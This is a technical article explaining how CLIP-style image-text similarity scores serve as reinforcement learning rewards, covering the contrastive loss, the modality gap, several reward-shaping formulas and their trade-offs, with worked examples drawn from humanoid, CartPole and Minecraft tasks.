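# Image-text similarity from CLIP-style models as a reward for reinforcement learning

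## What an image-text similarity reward is

An image-text similarity reward is a reinforcement learning reward based on how well a picture matches a sentence. A person describes the goal in ordinary words, a model such as CLIP scores how well each picture of the agent matches the description, and the agent learns to behave in ways that raise the score. The same score can train models that write captions or generate images, where the picture and text should also match. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021 as a model for recognising images. Its later use as a reward assumes that a network can learn what kneeling looks like, for example, from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, so that nobody has to define kneeling in code.

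### A humanoid that has to kneel

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as a framework for designing agents that learn from experience to maximise a single number, the reward. In an example from *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), a humanoid robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo has to learn to kneel. At every moment the simulation is in some state $s$, which includes the positions and speeds of the body parts. The agent chooses an action $a$, a set of forces at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent receives a reward $R$. The agent's policy, usually a neural network with some randomness in its choices, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action.

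What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards along a run, with later ones counting for less:

$$g = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rocamonde and colleagues set it to 0.95 for the humanoid and let each run last 100 steps, so a reward 20 steps away is worth about 36% of an immediate one, and a reward 50 steps away about 8%. An agent that kneels early and stays kneeling therefore collects more discounted reward than one that kneels late or only passes through a kneeling pose while falling.

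Someone has to supply the reward function $R$. The MuJoCo humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but it has none for kneeling. Height alone can't identify kneeling, because a squat or a sideways slump can put the centre of mass at the same level. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote down criteria for a human rater to judge kneeling, which required that both knees touch the floor and that the robot be neither losing its balance nor kneeling in mid-air. A programmer could turn part of this into a test of which body parts touch the ground, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is called sparse because it arrives only on success. An untrained humanoid flails and almost never passes the test, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

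A dense reward, which varies at every step, would give the agent credit for getting closer to kneeling. But the programmer then has to decide how much reward a partial kneel gets and how to weigh an upright torso against a bent knee. A figure lying face down may also have both knees on the floor, so the code has to rule that out. The lotus position would need a new reward function. The other standard approach is to learn the reward from people's judgments of the agent's behaviour, which takes a lot of human labour.

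A similarity reward replaces all of this with a goal prompt, a text description of the state the agent should reach, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is dense because every frame gets a score, but whether the score rises as the knees approach the floor depends on what the image-text model learned.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures and sentences

CLIP is a contrastive image-text encoder, which means a pair of networks whose training gives matching pictures and sentences nearby vectors. One network takes in an image, the other a sentence, and each ends in a projection to the same number of coordinates (512 in the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used to grade image captions). The resulting vector is the embedding of the picture or the sentence. The match score between an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$ is their cosine similarity,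 the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths. CLIP scales all embeddings to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption, but this scaled badly. A transformer that predicted captions learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order.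 Switching from prediction to matching made training another four times more efficient. CLIP therefore learns the easier task of matching the $N$ images in a batch to their $N$ captions. With the batch size of 32,768, there are over a billion possible image-caption pairs, of which 32,768 are correct.

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has two halves. For picture $i$ with embedding $x_i$ and its own caption $y_i$, the half that goes from images to texts is

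$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among all $N$ in the batch. The other half, $\mathcal{L}_{T \to I}$, swaps the roles and uses the probability of the right picture for each caption. The full loss is the average of the two. Researchers usually call it the contrastive loss or InfoNCE.

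The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in cosine similarity changes the probability assigned to each caption. If a picture scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a single rival, the right caption gets a probability of 51% at $\tau = 1$. It gets 67% at $\tau = 0.07$, where CLIP's training began, and over 99% at $\tau = 0.01$. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues had to keep it from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable, and its final value was 0.01.

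### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

CLIP typically gives a photograph and an accurate caption a cosine similarity far below 1. *Modest-Align* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIP scores for the pairs in four widely used collections of captioned images. COCO had the highest mean cosine, at 0.305. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to alignment. In each collection, between 90% and 93% of the pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.35, and only 64 of the roughly 3.5 million pairs in total scored 0.45 or more. Hessel and colleagues had reported a similar range in 2021, with values from about zero to about 0.4 and none negative.

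The formula partly explains this. If every cosine in the batch rose by 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor and the loss would not change. Training therefore constrains the differences between scores but not their absolute level. At a temperature of 0.01, small differences are enough. If a picture scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the 32,767 others, the right caption already gets a probability above 99.99%, so raising 0.30 to 0.90 would barely reduce the loss.

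The rest of the reason is that CLIP puts images and texts in two separate regions of their shared embedding space, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Across 5,000 COCO image-caption pairs, the centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the text embeddings, where all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. Each region is also narrow. Two arbitrary images had an average cosine of 0.47 and two arbitrary captions 0.51, both well above what an image typically scores with its own caption. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower average of around 0.3 within each kind, and an average near zero between images and texts, but it also finds two cones that do not overlap. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows the same separation in OpenAI's CLIP,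 in the CLIP of the open-data group LAION, and in FLAVA.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the combination of the initial weights and the loss. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone (in one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99), and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Training then fails to bring the cones together. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's trained image and text embeddings closer together, the loss at CLIP's temperature went up. This effect faded at higher temperatures. They also trained a model that started with a gap of only 0.04, and the gap grew to 0.75 during training.

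That last result suggests that the loss does more than preserve a gap created by initialisation, and later work adds evidence for this. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found a gap even when both encoders received the same kind of data, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap" instead. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start but separated immediately at a temperature of 0.01. They argue that this happens because moving the two sets apart shrinks the bottom of the fraction, and nothing prevents this when the encoders are independent.

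This explanation is incomplete, because a uniform drop in all the scores would cancel out. The push presumably comes from pairs that the encoders rank incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin. A small simulation by Liang and colleagues gives some support to this idea. With six artificial pairs, two of them mismatched, the resistance to closing the gap appeared, and without the mismatched pairs it vanished. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including insufficient training and captions that carry different information from their images. Researchers agree more on a weaker claim, that an encoder can reach the minimum of the contrastive loss without putting images and texts close together. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) offers a proof of this claim.

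For the humanoid, the low scores are mostly harmless. If every run lasts exactly 100 steps, adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's return equally and doesn't change their ranking. The constant does matter when a run can end early. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the run normally stops when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even an uninformative one, rewards the agent for keeping the pole up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early stop for this reason. The narrow range of the scores is a bigger concern. Scores for real photographs of all kinds, paired with their captions, mostly fall within 0.15 of one another. Scores for frames of one humanoid in one simulated room presumably differ by much less, and the agent has to learn from those differences.

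### One step of training

In the loop that Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid, the text encoder first turns "a humanoid robot kneeling" into an embedding, and the program stores it. This happens only once because the encoders stay frozen throughout, so the embedding never changes.

Then the humanoid moves. The current policy picks an action, the simulator computes the new state, and the program writes the old state, the action and the new state into a buffer that has no rewards in it yet. Once enough of these transitions have accumulated (3,200 in the humanoid experiments), the program takes the rendered image of each new state, written $\psi(s)$, and passes the images through CLIP's image encoder in one batch. The reward for a state is the cosine between its image embedding and the stored text embedding:

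$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \cos\big(\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(\text{goal prompt}),\ \text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(\psi(s))\big)$$

Each transition is stored with its reward in a second buffer, from which the learning algorithm draws examples. The delay between action and reward does not harm learning because the algorithm, soft actor-critic, can learn from stored experience. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. Each update moves the critic's estimate towards the computed reward plus 0.95 times its estimate for the next state. The update then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic estimates will have high returns, with a bonus for varied behaviour. For the humanoid, the algorithm spends the first 50,000 simulation steps only gathering data, then makes 100 updates for every 100 steps. Training continues for 10 million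 steps, so the image encoder has to process about 10 million rendered frames. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore spread rendering and scoring over four graphics processors, while the learning itself needed only one.

The goal prompt affects the policy only through this one number per frame. The training loop contains no other information about what kneeling is, so any error in the number directly affects the behaviour the policy learns.

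A generative vision-language model can also supply a reward. It takes the frame and a question such as "Is the robot kneeling?" and generates an answer, which a program converts into a number. A similarity reward is instead a graded score computed from the angle between two vectors, without a question or generated text.

### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

Rocamonde and colleagues describe most of the 2022 and 2023 work on rewards in their review of earlier research.

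- 2021: Radford and colleagues publish CLIP.
- 2021: Hessel and colleagues turn its cosine into CLIPScore, a grade for image captions.
- 2022: Liang and colleagues describe the modality gap.
- 2022: Cui and colleagues take rewards for robot manipulation from CLIP, mainly with a picture as the goal.
- 2022: Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell fine-tune CLIP's image encoder for robot tasks with written goals.
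- 2022: Fan and colleagues train MineCLIP, a CLIP model that scores play in the video game Minecraft.
- 2023: Du and colleagues fine-tune Flamingo, a generative vision-language model, to detect success.
- 2023: Sumers and colleagues use generative models to relabel an agent's past runs with new goals.
- 2023: Sontakke and colleagues present RoboCLIP, which takes its rewards mainly from a video demonstration.
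- 2023: Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP without fine-tuning and with one sentence per task.
- 2024: Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap to the contrastive loss itself.
- 2025: Liu and colleagues propose Modest-Align, a method for aligning images and text with little data.
- 2025: Klissarov and colleagues give embedding similarity its own section in a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning.
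- 2026: Mager and colleagues propose xNCE, a contrastive loss that also compares images with images and texts with texts.

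## Turning the raw similarity score into a usable reward

Raw cosine similarity is an awkward reward because most of it is constant and the part that varies is small. Suppose that, for the goal prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling", CLIP gives a score of 0.30 to a frame of the humanoid kneeling and 0.27 to a frame of it standing. These numbers are invented, but they lie in CLIP's usual range. The agent would then get 90% of the kneeling reward by standing still.

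The score also combines how much the robot looks like it is kneeling with how clearly the picture shows a robot at all. For example, a hypothetical frame C shows the humanoid standing as in frame B but closer to the camera, which raises the score of every sentence about a humanoid robot by 0.04. Frame C then scores 0.31 on the goal prompt, higher than the kneeling frame A. Rescaling the goal score can't fix this, because any order-preserving function of that score alone still ranks C above A. The reward also needs the frame's score on a second sentence for comparison.

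Suppose frames A and B both score 0.28 with the baseline prompt "a humanoid robot", and the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Suppose also that 31 negative prompts, which describe other poses, all score 0.27 with both frames. In frame C, the baseline prompt scores 0.32 and the negative prompts all score 0.31.

### When the constant does harm

When all runs have the same length, the constant doesn't change which behavior gets the higher return. Over 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that kneels throughout gets a return of 5.96, while one that stands throughout gets 5.37.

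This changes if the run stops once the agent reaches the goal. An agent that stands for ten steps and then kneels collects a total reward of only about 2.35, but it can collect 5.37 by never kneeling. The raw cosine therefore rewards the agent for avoiding the goal.

Subtracting the baseline score of 0.28 gives frame A a reward of 0.02 and frame B a reward of −0.01. Kneeling at step ten then returns about −0.07, compared with about −0.20 for never kneeling. But every step of standing now has a negative reward, so the agent gains from ending the run early by any means. If the run also stops when the robot falls, falling over at once returns −0.01, which is better than kneeling at step ten. The agent's incentive therefore depends on both the sign of the reward before success and the events that can end a run.

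The safest option is to remove early termination, as Rocamonde and colleagues did in CartPole. They also removed it in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, and made the hilltop an absorbing state, which the car cannot leave, so that its actions after arriving would not affect its return.

The small range of similarity scores is a separate problem. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes its weight relative to other terms in the learning objective, though not which policy has the highest return. In MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues gave soft actor-critic's bonus for varied behaviour a coefficient of 0.1, and a reward difference of 0.03 per step may have little effect by comparison. A task's own success reward can also outweigh the similarity reward.

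### Goal-baseline regularization

Rocamonde and colleagues use the baseline prompt to remove whatever is common to all pictures of the scene. Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the frame, the goal prompt and the baseline prompt, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

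where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength. The formula moves the frame's embedding part of the way towards the line, then measures how far it still is from the goal.

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing moves, and the reward is the plain cosine:

$$R_0(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|s-g\|^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2\,s\cdot g) = s\cdot g$$

At $\alpha = 1$ only the frame's position along the line counts. Write $c = g\cdot b$ for the similarity of the two sentences and $d = s\cdot g - s\cdot b$ for the frame's goal score minus its baseline score. The squared distance between $b$ and $g$ is $2(1-c)$, and the frame's projection lies a fraction

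$$t = \frac{1-c+d}{2(1-c)}$$

of the way from $b$ to $g$. What remains is a fraction $1-t$ of the distance, so the reward becomes

$$R_1(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2\cdot 2(1-c) = 1 - \frac{(1-c-d)^2}{4(1-c)}$$

The reward depends on the frame only through $d$, and it rises with $d$ as long as $d$ is below $1-c$. In that range, full regularization ranks frames by goal score minus baseline score. In the example, $1-c$ is 0.10, and $d$ is 0.02 for frame A and −0.01 for frame B. Frame A is therefore 60% of the way along the line, with a reward of 0.984, and frame B is 45% of the way along, with a reward of 0.970. Frame C also has a $d$ of −0.01, so it gets the same reward as frame B, and standing near the camera no longer gives an advantage.

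Intermediate strengths turn out to be simple mixtures. The part of $s$ that lies off the line is at right angles to it, and the formula shrinks that part by a factor of $1-\alpha$. Working this through gives

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2 R_0 + \big(1-(1-\alpha)^2\big) R_1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the plain cosine has only a quarter of the weight, and the rewards for frames A, B and C are 0.813, 0.795 and 0.805. Frame A, the kneeling one, ranks first whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.23.

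The formula improves the ranking of frames, but it does not enlarge the useful signal. At full strength, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.030 to 0.014, and the constant grows from roughly 0.3 to roughly 0.97. An agent whose runs can end early is therefore worse off than with the raw cosine, unless the programmer also subtracts a constant.

The reward can also misrank frames when the two prompts are nearly identical. If the prompts had a cosine of 0.98, the reward would peak at $d = 0.02$ and then fall, so a frame that matches the goal clearly better than the baseline ($d = 0.04$) would earn no more than a frame that matches both equally ($d = 0$). Because the direction from baseline to goal may also miss something that matters for the task, Rocamonde and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. They found most intermediate values better than either extreme, though regularization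 did not fix the humanoid poses that had failed with the plain cosine.

Implementing the formula requires deciding which line $L$ is. Rocamonde and colleagues call it the line "spanned by" the two embeddings, but in linear algebra two such vectors span a plane. The line through the two points and the parallel line through the origin both fit their remark that $\alpha = 1$ removes everything at right angles to $g - b$. At $\alpha = 1$, using the line through the origin instead changes the reward only by a constant (the rewards for frames A and B would be 0.509 and 0.495), but at intermediate values of $\alpha$ the two lines can rank frames differently.

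### Measuring change since the start of the run

Cui and colleagues' ZeST, from 2022, compares the change in the picture with a change in the text. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

$$r_t = (I_t - I_0)\cdot(T_{\text{goal}} - T_{\text{start}})$$

Here $I_t$ is the embedding of the current frame, $I_0$ is the embedding of the first frame of the run, and the two $T$s are sentence embeddings. For the start text, Adeniji and colleagues use a sentence describing the opposite action, so if the task is to open a microwave, the start text describes closing it.

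Multiplying out the product shows how close this is to goal-baseline regularization:

$$r_t = (I_t\cdot T_{\text{goal}} - I_t\cdot T_{\text{start}}) - (I_0\cdot T_{\text{goal}} - I_0\cdot T_{\text{start}})$$

The second bracket stays the same throughout a run. If the start text is the baseline prompt, the first bracket is $d$, so within one run both methods rank frames the same way in the usual range. But this reward no longer includes the constant. In a run that begins with the humanoid standing as in frame B, frames B and C earn 0 and frame A earns 0.03.

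A drawback is that a frame's reward now depends on the first frame of the run. If the next run begins with the robot already kneeling, frame A earns 0 and frame B −0.03. The critic is then trained on different rewards for identical states unless its input also includes the first frame. The method also needs a sensible opposite for every task, which exists for "open the microwave" but is not obvious for a pose such as the lotus position. Opposite instructions also tend to share most of their words, so their embeddings are presumably close together, which makes the text difference short and the reward small.

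A network can learn such a comparison from video. Adeniji and colleagues took most of their rewards from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people with written annotations. R3M computes its score from the first frame, the current frame and the sentence, and its training pushes the score up as a video progresses. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARVL* that unmodified scores from vision-language models often don't track task progress. They split each robot task into stages and combine a fine-tuned vision-language model with a method they call task direction projection.

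### Comparing the goal with other sentences

A baseline prompt answers whether the frame looks more like the goal than like the ordinary scene. Negative prompts let the program ask whether it looks more like this goal than like many others. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, feed all the scores into the same kind of fraction that appears in CLIP's training loss:

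$$P(s) = \frac{\exp(s\cdot g/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The $y_j$ are the embeddings of all $N$ sentences, including the goal prompt. This operation is a softmax, and $1/\tau$ is the logit scale, which is 100 at CLIP's final temperature. The reward is 1 if $P$ is higher than a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

In the example there are 32 sentences, and for the kneeling frame

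$$P(A) = \frac{e^{30}}{e^{30} + 31\,e^{27}} = \frac{1}{1 + 31\,e^{-3}} \approx 0.39$$

For the standing frame, all 32 sentences score the same, so $P(B)$ is 1/32, or about 0.03. Frame C also gives 1/32, because a shift that affects every sentence equally cancels out. With $\beta = 0.3$, frame A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Frame A's result depends heavily on the temperature, and at $\tau = 0.07$ it would get only 0.047.

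Because the reward is 0 until success, the agent gains nothing by delaying, so Baumli and colleagues can end each run as soon as it earns a 1. Discounting also makes an early 1 worth more than a late one. However, the agent gets no reward for getting closer, so it has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything. A single frame that wrongly clears the threshold $\beta$ also earns the full reward and ends the run. Raising $\beta$ makes such errors rarer but causes the program to miss more real successes.

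The threshold $\beta$ only makes sense for a given number of negative prompts, because $P$ depends on that number. With the same scores, frame A would get 0.74 if there were 7 negatives instead of 31, and 0.02 if there were 999. A programmer who adds goals to the list therefore has to set $\beta$ again.

### Choosing the negative prompts

Baumli and colleagues draw the negatives at random from their task set, a list of goals the agent can achieve. They draw them once and keep them throughout training, because redrawing them would give the same frame different rewards at different times.

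The negatives should describe the same scene. Suppose the 31 negatives were about soup and traffic, and scored 0.15 with every frame of the humanoid. The kneeling and standing frames would then both get a $P$ above 0.999, so the reward would indicate that the picture shows a humanoid robot but would barely distinguish the two poses.

Negatives too close in meaning to the goal prompt cause the opposite error. If one of them were "a humanoid robot on its knees" and scored 0.30 like the goal prompt, frame A would fall from 0.39 to 0.29 and miss a threshold of 0.3. A good negative is false when the task is done but true of a state the agent might confuse with success. A simple way to write one is to change an important word of the goal prompt, such as "kneeling" to "squatting". A task set contains such near misses only by luck. Baumli and colleagues leave generating negatives with a language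 model to future work.

Even with good negatives, a poor match can get a high reward, because the softmax measures only relative fit. A blurred frame that scores 0.20 on the goal and 0.15 on all 31 negatives gets a $P$ of 0.83, twice that of the kneeling frame, although it matches the goal sentence far worse. Requiring a minimum raw goal score would prevent this, but would add another number to tune.

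Researchers who train image generators use similar comparisons. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization* (2024) introduces TextNorm, which adjusts the reward for a prompt relative to the rewards the same image gets for contrasting prompts. TextNorm is meant to limit the damage from excessive optimization, which can worsen both the image and its match with the text.

### Paying for everything above chance

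A threshold throws away the difference between a near miss and a hopeless frame. MineCLIP, the CLIP model for Minecraft, keeps some of it with a formula that Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, adopt for their own encoder:

$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

If the encoder gave all $N$ sentences the same score, the goal prompt would get a probability of $1/N$. The formula subtracts this chance level and sets the reward to zero when the probability is below it. Jiang and colleagues compute $P_t$ from the agent's latest 16 frames, so the encoder can respond to movement as well as appearance.

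Frame A now gets a reward of 0.39 − 0.03, or about 0.36, and frames B and C get 0. The formula has widened the gap from 0.03 to about 0.36 and removed the constant. With the negatives held at 0.27, a goal score of 0.28 would give a reward of 0.05 and a score of 0.29 would give 0.16, so the reward grows as the agent approaches the pose.

The reward is flat when the goal score is below chance, so raising the score from 0.25 to 0.27 earns nothing, even if the agent has made real progress from lying on the floor to sitting up. The formula therefore suits tasks in which random behaviour sometimes raises the goal score above the scores of the alternatives. The agent can also earn this reward again at every step, so there is still an incentive to loiter, though a weaker one.

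Jiang and colleagues limit that incentive by weighting the formula. Their agents get 100 for completing the task, plus the similarity reward times a coefficient. They tried coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on two tasks with three encoders, and 0.1 did best in five of the six comparisons. One possible reason is that a coefficient of 1 makes the similarity reward too large. With their discount factor of 0.99 and up to 500 steps in the longer tasks, an agent that scored close to the maximum at every step could collect a discounted total of almost 100 without ever finishing, about as much as for finishing at once. With a coefficient of 0.1, it could collect at most 10.

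### Paying only for new records

DECKARD, the Minecraft agent that Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) present in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, uses MineCLIP without negative prompts. A language model guesses which items the agent needs in order to craft a target item, and the agent trains a separate policy for each item it has to collect. While it learns to collect one, its similarity reward is

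$$r_t = 0.005 \times \max(0,\ \bar{m}_t - 21)$$

where $\bar{m}_t$ is the average of MineCLIP's alignment score over the last 50 steps. The agent receives this only when the alignment score reaches a new maximum for the episode, and it gets an extra 1 when the item enters its inventory.

Each part deals with one defect. Subtracting 21 removes most of the constant. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, so 21 would correspond to a cosine of 0.21. The factor 0.005 keeps each similarity reward small beside the reward of 1 for success. The average smooths out noise. When Adeniji and colleagues plotted the scores of R3M, the video model InternVideo, and CLIP with the ZeST formula over expert runs on robot tasks, all three fluctuated instead of rising steadily as the expert made progress.

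The rule about new maxima prevents the agent from collecting the same reward again by staying where it is. After 50 steps like frame A, the formula gives 0.005 × (30 − 21) = 0.045, and after 50 steps like frame B, it gives 0.030. Frame C would give 0.050, because the formula does not compare the goal with another sentence.

The total reward depends on whether a new maximum means a maximum of the raw score or of the average. Suppose an agent has stood at a score of 27 for a while, then kneels and stays at 30. If the raw score counts, only the first kneeling frame is rewarded, and the reward is about 0.03 because the average has hardly moved. If the average counts, each of the next 50 steps sets a record, and the rewards add up to about 1.9, more than the reward for success. Nottingham and colleagues' wording fits the raw score better. Under either rule, a slow climb with many small records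 is rewarded more than a quick one, because every record earns the full amount above 21. Rewarding only the increase over the previous record would avoid this.

The recipe suits tasks that end with an event, such as picking up an item, but not tasks like kneeling and staying down, where the agent should earn reward for holding the pose. One misleading frame early in a run can also produce a high score that later progress never beats. The reward also depends on the best score so far, which the agent cannot see in the current image. The constants 21 and 0.005 are specific to MineCLIP's scores and need new values for any other encoder.

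### Running normalization

A general tool of reinforcement learning needs neither a second sentence nor hand-picked constants. The program keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the rewards so far and replaces each reward $r$ by

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the agent has spent half its time in frame A and half in frame B, the mean is 0.285 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so A receives a reward of +1 and B receives −1. Normalization has widened the gap between them from 0.03 to 2. But frame C would receive +1.67, because normalization keeps the raw scores in the same order, even where that order is wrong.

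The normalized rewards also change as the agent learns. Early in training, when one frame in a hundred shows kneeling, frame A gets about +10 and frame B −0.1. Once the agent kneels 90% of the time, frame A gets +0.33 and frame B −3. An algorithm that learns from stored experience then mixes rewards from different stages of training, unless it stores the raw scores and normalizes them again at each update. If all frames look nearly alike, $\sigma$ is tiny and the formula magnifies noise. Negative rewards also bring back the incentive to end a run early, so some programs divide by $\sigma$ without subtracting the mean.

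With several goals, the mean can be computed separately for each goal or shared across all of them. If kneeling frames typically score 0.28 on their prompt and lotus frames 0.24 on theirs, a shared mean of 0.26 makes the reward positive for one task and negative for the other, whatever the agent does. *PRDP* (2024) describes a similar problem in image generation. DDPO, an algorithm that trains image generators by reinforcement learning, can normalize rewards separately for each prompt. But on a collection of 100,000 prompts, each prompt came up only about five times during training, too rarely for a reliable mean, so DDPO used one mean for all prompts. Its training became unstable, and *PRDP* suggests the shared mean as the cause. That reward came from a model of human preferences, but the same reasoning applies to cosines, since their typical level also differs from prompt to prompt.

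### Describing the end state or naming the action

All these formulas rework scores that depend on the prompt's wording. Baumli and colleagues tested the wording with an agent that had to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Two of their four templates named the action ("Open [TASK]" and "Open the [TASK] app"), and two described the result ("Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android"). Agents trained on the more descriptive and specific prompts did better by the true measure of success. The researchers suspect this is because the captions in CLIP's training data describe pictures and rarely give orders. Another reason is that a single frame can show an open app but not the act of opening it.

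Rocamonde and colleagues' prompts likewise describe a finished state and often add a visible detail that identifies it. The goal for MountainCar was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", with "a car in the mountain" as the baseline. They used the first prompts they thought of. When a baseline is used, any extra word in the goal prompt also affects the direction from $b$ to $g$. Their prompt for the splits mentions a robot "practicing gymnastics", which the baseline "a humanoid robot" does not, so under regularization a frame could get a higher reward by looking like any kind of gymnastics.

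Prompts for Minecraft do name the action, as in Jiang and colleagues' "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". Their encoder was trained on video clips paired with the players' speech, and it scores 16 frames at a time. So the better rule is probably to write prompts like the text paired with similar images or clips in the encoder's training data.

Adeniji and colleagues' results complicate this. They used similarity rewards only to pretrain a robot agent, which then learned the real task from a hand-written reward, and they compared six styles of prompt. For picking up a cup, varied wordings with fitting verbs and nouns gave the best results, but the styles did not differ greatly. When the similarity reward was the only pretraining signal, even snippets from Shakespeare, one of the six styles, prepared the agent about as well as the best robot instructions. They fell far behind only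 when the agent also received a bonus for exploring. A similarity reward can thus be useful in pretraining because it makes the agent do varied things, even if the text has nothing to do with the task. This is weak evidence about rewards that have to define the task alone, because the wrong text would then give the agent the wrong goal.

For another task, placing a phone on its base, they ran the pretrained agent with ten wordings of the instruction and kept the wording that earned the highest return. This improved the results, but choosing the wording this way requires a ground-truth reward, which the similarity reward was meant to replace.

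### Which formula suits which case

The values for frames A (kneeling), B (standing) and C (standing near the camera) are calculated from the invented scores above. For the change formula, the run starts in frame B and the start text is the baseline prompt. Each DECKARD value is a single reward given after 50 such frames. For running normalization, the agent is assumed to have spent equal time in A and B so far.

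| Formula | A | B | C | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | Runs of fixed length with a steady camera and background | Large constant; rewards clearer pictures of the robot |
| Goal-baseline regularization, α = 1 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.970 | Poses to hold in runs of fixed length | Even larger constant and smaller gap; needs a baseline prompt |
| Image change × text change | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | Tasks with a clear opposite and similar starting states | Value of a frame depends on where the run began |
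| Softmax with threshold 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Many goals in one environment; runs that end at success | No credit for progress; threshold depends on the number of negatives |
| max(P − 1/N, 0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | Guidance towards a goal that random behaviour sometimes approaches | Flat below chance; some reward for loitering |
| DECKARD's recipe | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.050 | Collecting an item or triggering an event, alongside a success reward | No pay for holding a state; constants fit one encoder |
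| Running normalization | +1 | −1 | +1.67 | Correct rankings with too small a range | Values drift during training; several goals need separate means |

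## Using an off-the-shelf encoder: simple control, humanoid poses, household and phone tasks

All of these formulas depend on the encoder giving higher scores to frames that are closer to the goal. Whether an encoder does this without fine-tuning depends on its size and training data, how the simulator renders the scene, and the camera's position. Rocamonde and colleagues varied the encoder, the graphics and the camera in 2023, and later work has tested several of their conclusions.

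### CartPole and MountainCar

For CartPole, the goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline prompt was "pole and cart". Before training, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the angle of the pole. The reward peaked when the pole was upright, and regularization hardly changed the curve. They then trained an agent for 3 million steps with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and suits tasks with few actions. Each run lasted 200 steps without the early stop, so the agent could learn only from the similarity reward. For most regularization strengths, the agent succeeded in every test run.

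MountainCar is harder because the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, so the car must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The standard graphics show the hill as a thin curve and the car as a simple shape. With them, the reward peaked at roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and no agent learned the task.

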